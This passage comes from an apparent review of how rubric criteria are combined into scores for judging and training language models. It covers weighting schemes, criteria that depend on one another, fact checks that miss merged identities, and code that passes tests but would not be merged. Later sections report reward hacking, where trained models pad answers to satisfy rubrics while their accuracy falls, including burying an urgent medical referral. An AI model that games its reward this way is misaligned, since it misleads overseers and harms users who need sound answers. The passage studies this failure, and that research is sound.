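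Implicit aggregation produced the best models overall, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle". The rubric itself clearly helped. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with implicit aggregation scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on overall scores without a rubric and 31.7% for one whose judge had a reference answer instead of a rubric. Removing the importance labels raised a score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights may have mattered less than the rubric.

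*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with the same criteria each time, changing only how they combined those criteria. "Coverage" is the score on the kind of detailed rubric used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

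| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With equal weights, a weighted sum gives as much credit for an easy reminder to drink water as for a difficult decision about urgent care. When the researchers edited answers to 300 cases, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping criteria changes how much a model gains from improving on one of them. Suppose five of ten equally weighted criteria earn credit only if all five are met. If the model meets each of the other four half the time, learning to meet the fifth adds at most 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or 3% of the total reward, compared with 10% under a plain sum. If it meets each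 of the other four 95% of the time, the gain can reach 41%.

Changing the rule recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and every trained model in the table remained well below the untrained one. In science, where criteria required derivations, not just mentions, neither alternative recovered more than 3.2 points. A model did all the grading, although a blind comparison without a rubric also favoured the untrained medical model over the one trained on the sum.

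### Weights learned from people

Weights can also come from human scores. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that learns from human judgments how to combine yes/no answers into an overall verdict. Such weights depend on the examples used to fit them. RAND's weights, which were fitted to synthetic examples, did poorly on real essays.

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on conversations with technical-support chatbots. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered nine questions about each conversation in separate calls. Eight covered qualities such as conciseness and citations, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be overall. A small neural network learned to predict each human rater's satisfaction score, from 1 to 4, using 741 ratings of artificial conversations. The researchers then tested it on 223 real conversations.

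| Basis for the prediction | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's overall answer | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The overall answer, adjusted to each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine answers, adjusted to each rater | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| The same without the overall answer | 0.554 | 0.287 |
| The model's answers plus the rater's own answers to the eight narrow questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

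The second row is the fair baseline because it used the same human scores, and comparison with it shows that the narrow questions added information. The overall answer also helped, but dropping the question about whether citations were present hurt the predictions more. Even with the rater's own answers to all eight narrow questions, the network could not fully predict the rater's overall verdict.

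The sizes of these gains are doubtful because the reported errors and correlations are inconsistent. On the artificial conversations, always guessing the average gave an error of 0.82. With a correlation of 0.40, the error can't be lower than 0.75 (0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²)), but Hashemi and colleagues report 0.396. Both measures still rank the five methods in the same order.

### Weights proposed by a model

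In *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model reads the question, proposes a percentage weight for each quality, and scores two answers on each quality separately. A program then computes each answer's weighted sum. Using four models and four sets of human preferences, the researchers compared this method with asking the model to combine its own scores.

The program's sum agreed with people more often in 14 of the 16 comparisons and tied in one. For GPT-4, the difference ranged from −1.5 to +2.5 percentage points. For Mistral-7B, a much weaker judge, it ranged from +2.5 to +14. This is some evidence that weak judges benefit when they don't have to combine verdicts themselves. But the models are old, and Mistral-7B still chose the better answer only 39% of the time on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, where random guessing would give 50%.

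An earlier version of the study, *Decompose and Aggregate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared the models' weights with people's by measuring the distance between their rankings of the qualities by importance, where 0 means identical rankings. The average distance was 0.39 to 0.49 between a model and a person, and 0.35 between two people. The models therefore differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other, but people did not agree closely on the weights either.

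### Criteria that depend on one another

Many real criteria depend on others, but a plain sum treats each one as meaningful on its own, which fits Chen and colleagues' definition of criteria as independent units. For example, credit for explaining how a dose was calculated should shrink if the dose is wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical warning should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found at least one such dependency in 92% of HealthBench's rubrics. Human annotators accepted 92% of 180 dependencies sampled from three benchmarks.

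Their method, GEAR, discounts a criterion when the judge doubts the condition it depends on. If pᵢ is the judge's probability that the output satisfies criterion i, and criterion i depends on criterion j, the adjusted probability is

qᵢ = pᵢ × [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ]

where λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether criterion i applies at all. With several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies their factors. Suppose the judge gives a 10% chance that the dose is right and a 90% chance that the explanation is good. If the dose is a strong prerequisite, the explanation counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25, where a plain sum would count 0.9.

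Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than the plain sum, probably because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes valid credit for other criteria. On HealthBench, randomly rearranging the dependencies gave no gain, so the improvement did not come only from discounting some criteria. People preferred answers from the GEAR-trained models in 73% of the comparisons that were not ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether they were medically or legally correct.

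More than half of GEAR's gain did not require a new formula. When the researchers wrote each condition into the criterion that depended on it and used a plain sum, the average score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A criterion rewritten this way is less local, because the judge has to check the condition too. GEAR cannot represent alternatives, such as when either of two treatments would be acceptable, or supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

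### Where the whole-output judgment comes back in

Someone always has to decide how far one quality makes up for another. The methods differ in who decides and what they have seen.

| Method | Who weighs the criteria | What they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights or "all must pass" | The rubric's author | Usually only the task |
| Weights learned from human scores | The people who scored the training examples | Other outputs |
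| Weights proposed by a model | The model | The question but not the answers |
| One score with the rubric in view | The judge | The output itself |

The last row is the only one where the judge has to weigh everything while reading the output, which is the task that small checks were supposed to remove. *HD-Eval* (2024) argues that a model that combines the verdicts adds its own bias, and recommends learned rules that people can inspect. But *LLM-Rubric* uses whole-output judgments twice, since its network learns from people's overall scores and takes the model's overall answer as an input.

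The fewer groups the criteria are sorted into, the closer the judge comes to judging the whole answer. In the main method of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge gives one verdict on each of two to five groups of criteria. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, so that the judge passed or failed the whole answer, appropriateness was 36.9, compared with 36.8 for the separate groups. But the single-group reward was less useful for training, because about two thirds of the time all eight answers to a question received the same score.

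Whole-output judgment can also affect the overall verdict when the stated method doesn't include it. A developer who adjusts the weights until the totals match her own impression of the outputs does much the same as Sadler's teachers, who changed their criterion marks until the grade looked right.

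## When every part passes and the whole fails

No aggregation rule can catch a bad output that passes every check. Some of these outputs pass only because the list lacked an easy check. In others, the parts are all sound but fit together badly, and these cases seem to support Sadler's view that marks on separate criteria can miss the quality of the whole.

### True facts about the wrong person

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used way to check a text one claim at a time. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. Another model then checks each fact against passages it looks up in Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the passages support. It doesn't measure what the text leaves out or how the facts relate to each other.

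Chiang and Lee (2024) showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that checking each fact separately can miss errors in how the facts are combined. They chose 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share (4.6 people per name on average) and had chatbots write a biography for each name from retrieved Wikipedia passages. One biography of "Dick Hanley" combined the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, with the death year of a man known for American football, 1970. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though it describes a man who never existed.

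Their corrected version, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks each fact in it against that page alone. Hired annotators used both scores to rate 100 biographies from each of three models, and the researchers also built an automatic version.

| Model | FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, by people | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
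|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

When human annotators required all the facts in a biography to fit the same person, Llama's score fell by 16 points, to below Tulu's. The automatic version showed a drop only about half as large. GPT-3.5 counted the people described in each biography almost as well as the annotators did, so most of the difference probably came from choosing the page or checking the facts.

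Even the corrected score can be too high. One biography merged three men called John Hemming and still scored 71%, because the score measures the share of facts that are supported, not whether the person described exists. Chiang and Lee chose names likely to cause confusion and tested models from 2023, so their figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### True events in a misleading order

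*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from 1,303 correct summaries of literary texts and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary that presented them in the shuffled order. In one original, Mike is violent, and Amy then breaks up with him and goes out with John. In the altered version, every event is still true, but Amy's outing with John seems to provoke the violence.

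The researchers made four versions of each lie. In the version that was easiest to detect, 80–90% of pairs of events changed order, and in the hardest only 5–15% did. The table shows AUC, which here is the probability that a method scores a correct summary above a misleading one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (each fact alone) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
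| AlignScore (each sentence alone) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| One score for the whole summary | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore (each fact, plus the order of events) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

All the methods except AlignScore used GPT-4o mini. FActScore fell to chance because shuffling leaves every fact true, so a stronger model would not fix the problem. GPT-4o mini did better when it read the whole summary, but this did not help every judge. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.51 that way, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.63.

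DoveScore, the researchers' own method, first confirms each fact. It then compares the order of the confirmed events in the source with their order in the summary:

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

α is the share of facts that are events, E and D are the shares of events and of other facts that the source supports, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose 80% of a summary's facts are events, the source supports every fact, and 10% of the event pairs are in the wrong order. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. A correct summary gets the same score if the judge wrongly rejects 8% of its facts, which may be why small changes in order were so hard to detect. With the order check, fact-by-fact checking did as well as the whole-summary judge, but neither method was accurate.

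### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are local checks too. Each one runs the code on a particular input and compares the result with the expected output. A test for a function that extracts part of a text might check that it returns "hel" when asked for the first three characters of "hello". Code can pass every such test and still lack documentation or be hard to change.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

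Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. If 40% of all test-passing work were ready to merge, there would still be a 13% chance that none of four random examples were ready. METR called its review "holistic", but the reviewers used a list of five possible faults and accepted work only if it had none of them. All four that passed the tests had too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The study therefore mainly shows that the original tests covered too little, and a longer checklist would have caught most of what the reviewers found.

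METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing who had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code by running tests, and 265 of the changes had passed those tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average across the five models, the share of tasks solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

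Some of the changes that the maintainers rejected had only stylistic faults, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem. The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks, and found a valid one for only one task. Failing the tests was therefore a much more reliable sign of bad code than passing them was of good code. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually can, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller today.

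### Coherence, arguments and stories

Few experiments compare criterion scores with experts' overall judgments of long arguments or stories. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to split coherence into sentence-level judgments. A model with 3 billion parameters judged, one sentence at a time, whether a chatbot's reply was coherent with the conversation. It then judged whether the whole reply was coherent, with its earlier answers added to the prompt.

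On 360 replies, asking the sentence questions before the overall question slightly raised the correlation with human ratings of coherence, from 0.399 to 0.435. The method worked poorly without the overall question, perhaps because that question specified what to assess. The replies also averaged only about 23 words.

On news summaries, DecompEval slightly outperformed a judge trained for the task on consistency with the source (0.455 against 0.446) but did much worse on coherence (0.341 against 0.575). Coherence may be harder to judge in pieces than consistency, but DecompEval also did worse on fluency, which it scored sentence by sentence. BinEval's yes/no questions later did well on coherence with the same collection. However, the summaries are only about 64 words long, so they are a poor test of whether someone can judge a long text in pieces.

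Nagl found that nobody had tested automatic graders of legal arguments on follow-on errors or on defensible solutions that depart from the model answer. Both require a grader to judge a step in light of earlier ones.

Recent evidence on creative writing favors rubrics more than Zou and Xu's argument would suggest. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of writing criteria raised its score on a creative-writing benchmark from 27.9 to 35.0. Two model judges that saw no rubric almost never preferred the untrained model's writing. The researchers do not know why the writing improved. No literary expert took part, and the untrained model may have been so weak that the gains came from basic improvements, which are little evidence of literary quality.

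### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

In other fields, training on rubrics has made answers worse overall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

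At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three frontier models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

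A better judge can reduce such errors, but answers can still improve on the rubric while getting worse overall. The frontier models compared medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the one trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

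The rubrics help explain the difference. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that rewarded containing something, and fell slightly for the others. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and they trained each version only once.

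*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the same reversal in the medical model whose appropriateness fell as its coverage rose. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. One of them was that the answer must not bury the referral in long text.

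The effect varied in size and direction by field. The last two columns show how often two judges preferred the untrained model when they saw no rubric.

| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
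| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges gave opposite verdicts on science, so a model's overall verdict is not a dependable measure of quality either. The medical result is more convincing because the two judges agree with each other and with the physicians' criteria.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that outputs can get worse even on qualities the rubric covers. They grouped the criteria by the quality each one measured, and some of these qualities got worse as the total score rose. Training favoured the qualities with the most criteria.

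Developers can look for this kind of failure during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, a constant bias in either judge cannot explain the difference. But if both judges apply the same rubric, neither one's scores will reflect a fault that the rubric leaves out. Finding such a fault requires a comparison without the rubric, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues ran.

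### Why training makes these failures more common

Training can make bad answers that pass every criterion more common, even if it does not favour them over good ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers pass every criterion and are good, 1% pass every criterion and are bad, and the other 89% fail at least one. Good and bad answers that pass get the same reward. If training increases the probability of both by the same factor until every answer passes, the bad ones rise from 1% of all answers to about 9% (1/11).

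Training may also favour the bad answers, because under a weighted sum easy reminders can earn as much as difficult decisions.

Criteria can also stop indicating quality once a model is trained on them. Doctors who mention dehydration may tend to give more careful answers, but a model that earns points for the word will mention it whether or not it matters to the patient. A rubric that agreed well with experts before training may agree with them much less afterwards, so it isn't enough to test it only on answers from writers or models that weren't trained to satisfy it.

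### Adding the missing criterion

Supporters of rubrics can reply that each of these failures comes from a missing criterion. The table shows what adding one could have done in each case.

| Failure | Added check | Would it catch the failure? | Is it local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biography merges several people | Facts that seem to be about one person must fit one person's page | Mostly, when people apply it | Partly, because grouping the facts takes the whole biography |
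| True events appear in a misleading order | The events must follow the source's order | Sometimes | Partly, because it compares events in pairs |
| Code lacks documentation or proper formatting | The code must have both | Yes | Yes |
| Code works but is hard to maintain | A design rule written by a maintainer | Yes, if the maintainer foresees the fault | Often |
| A long answer buries urgent advice | The urgent advice must come first | Probably | Yes, if the case is clearly urgent |
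| An answer is complete but padded and less accurate | The answer must be good overall | Only if the judge is capable enough | No |

Checking the order of events can easily be split into smaller checks. If each event in a list comes before the next one, the whole list is in order, so a summary with 15 events needs only 14 checks. But the source texts average about 4,200 words, and each check requires the judge to find two events in one of them. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right on 95% of checks would pass a correct summary on all 14 only 49% of the time. The judge also has to recognize flashbacks, where a summary tells events out of order without misleading the reader. Zheng and colleagues had the model sort the whole list in one step to save computation, and they leave open how much this reduces accuracy.

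Facts can be in the right order and still be wrongly connected. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence in which Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and neither happened before the other, so the checks on people and order would miss the false causal link.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious attempt to write down what maintainers want from code. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, and some of their criteria are "blockers" that a solution must meet to score above zero. Programs check many of the criteria, such as whether the agent changed only the files it needed to, and a language model judges matters such as readability. Version 1.1 still combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric,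 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

One task asked for a new function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The result looks the same to a user, but it could break if someone later changes where the function sends its text. A blocker catches this. The check is fairly local, because a judge only has to look at the places where the code prints warnings, but foreseeing the fault was difficult.

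To find gaps in the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution and then tries to fail with a good one. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any solution that meets the criteria. They do not report a METR-style blind review of passing solutions, which would test that claim.

Added criteria have helped less in training. A word limit is a very local check, but when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used one to make the medical answers 42% shorter, appropriateness hardly changed (27.1 against 26.0). The paper also tested a "failure clause" in each group of criteria, which cancels the credit for the whole group if the answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care. Before training, recommending a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points with these clauses, but raised it by 0.3 under the plain sum. After training, the model with the clauses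 scored 36.8 for appropriateness and one without them scored 34.5, a difference that could be chance variation between runs. Both were still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because adding more material still raised the reward.

The remaining option is to add a criterion that the output must be good overall. As one of 21 equally weighted criteria, it would determine less than 5% of the score, and a model could make up for failing it by meeting one more easy criterion. Requiring every output to meet it would prevent this, but a judge too weak to assess the whole output could not apply it. The second remedy that Xia and colleagues propose also needs a person or model to judge whole answers, because it uses overall preferences between answers to find qualities missing from the rubric. It generally improved answers in their chat, science and medical experiments.
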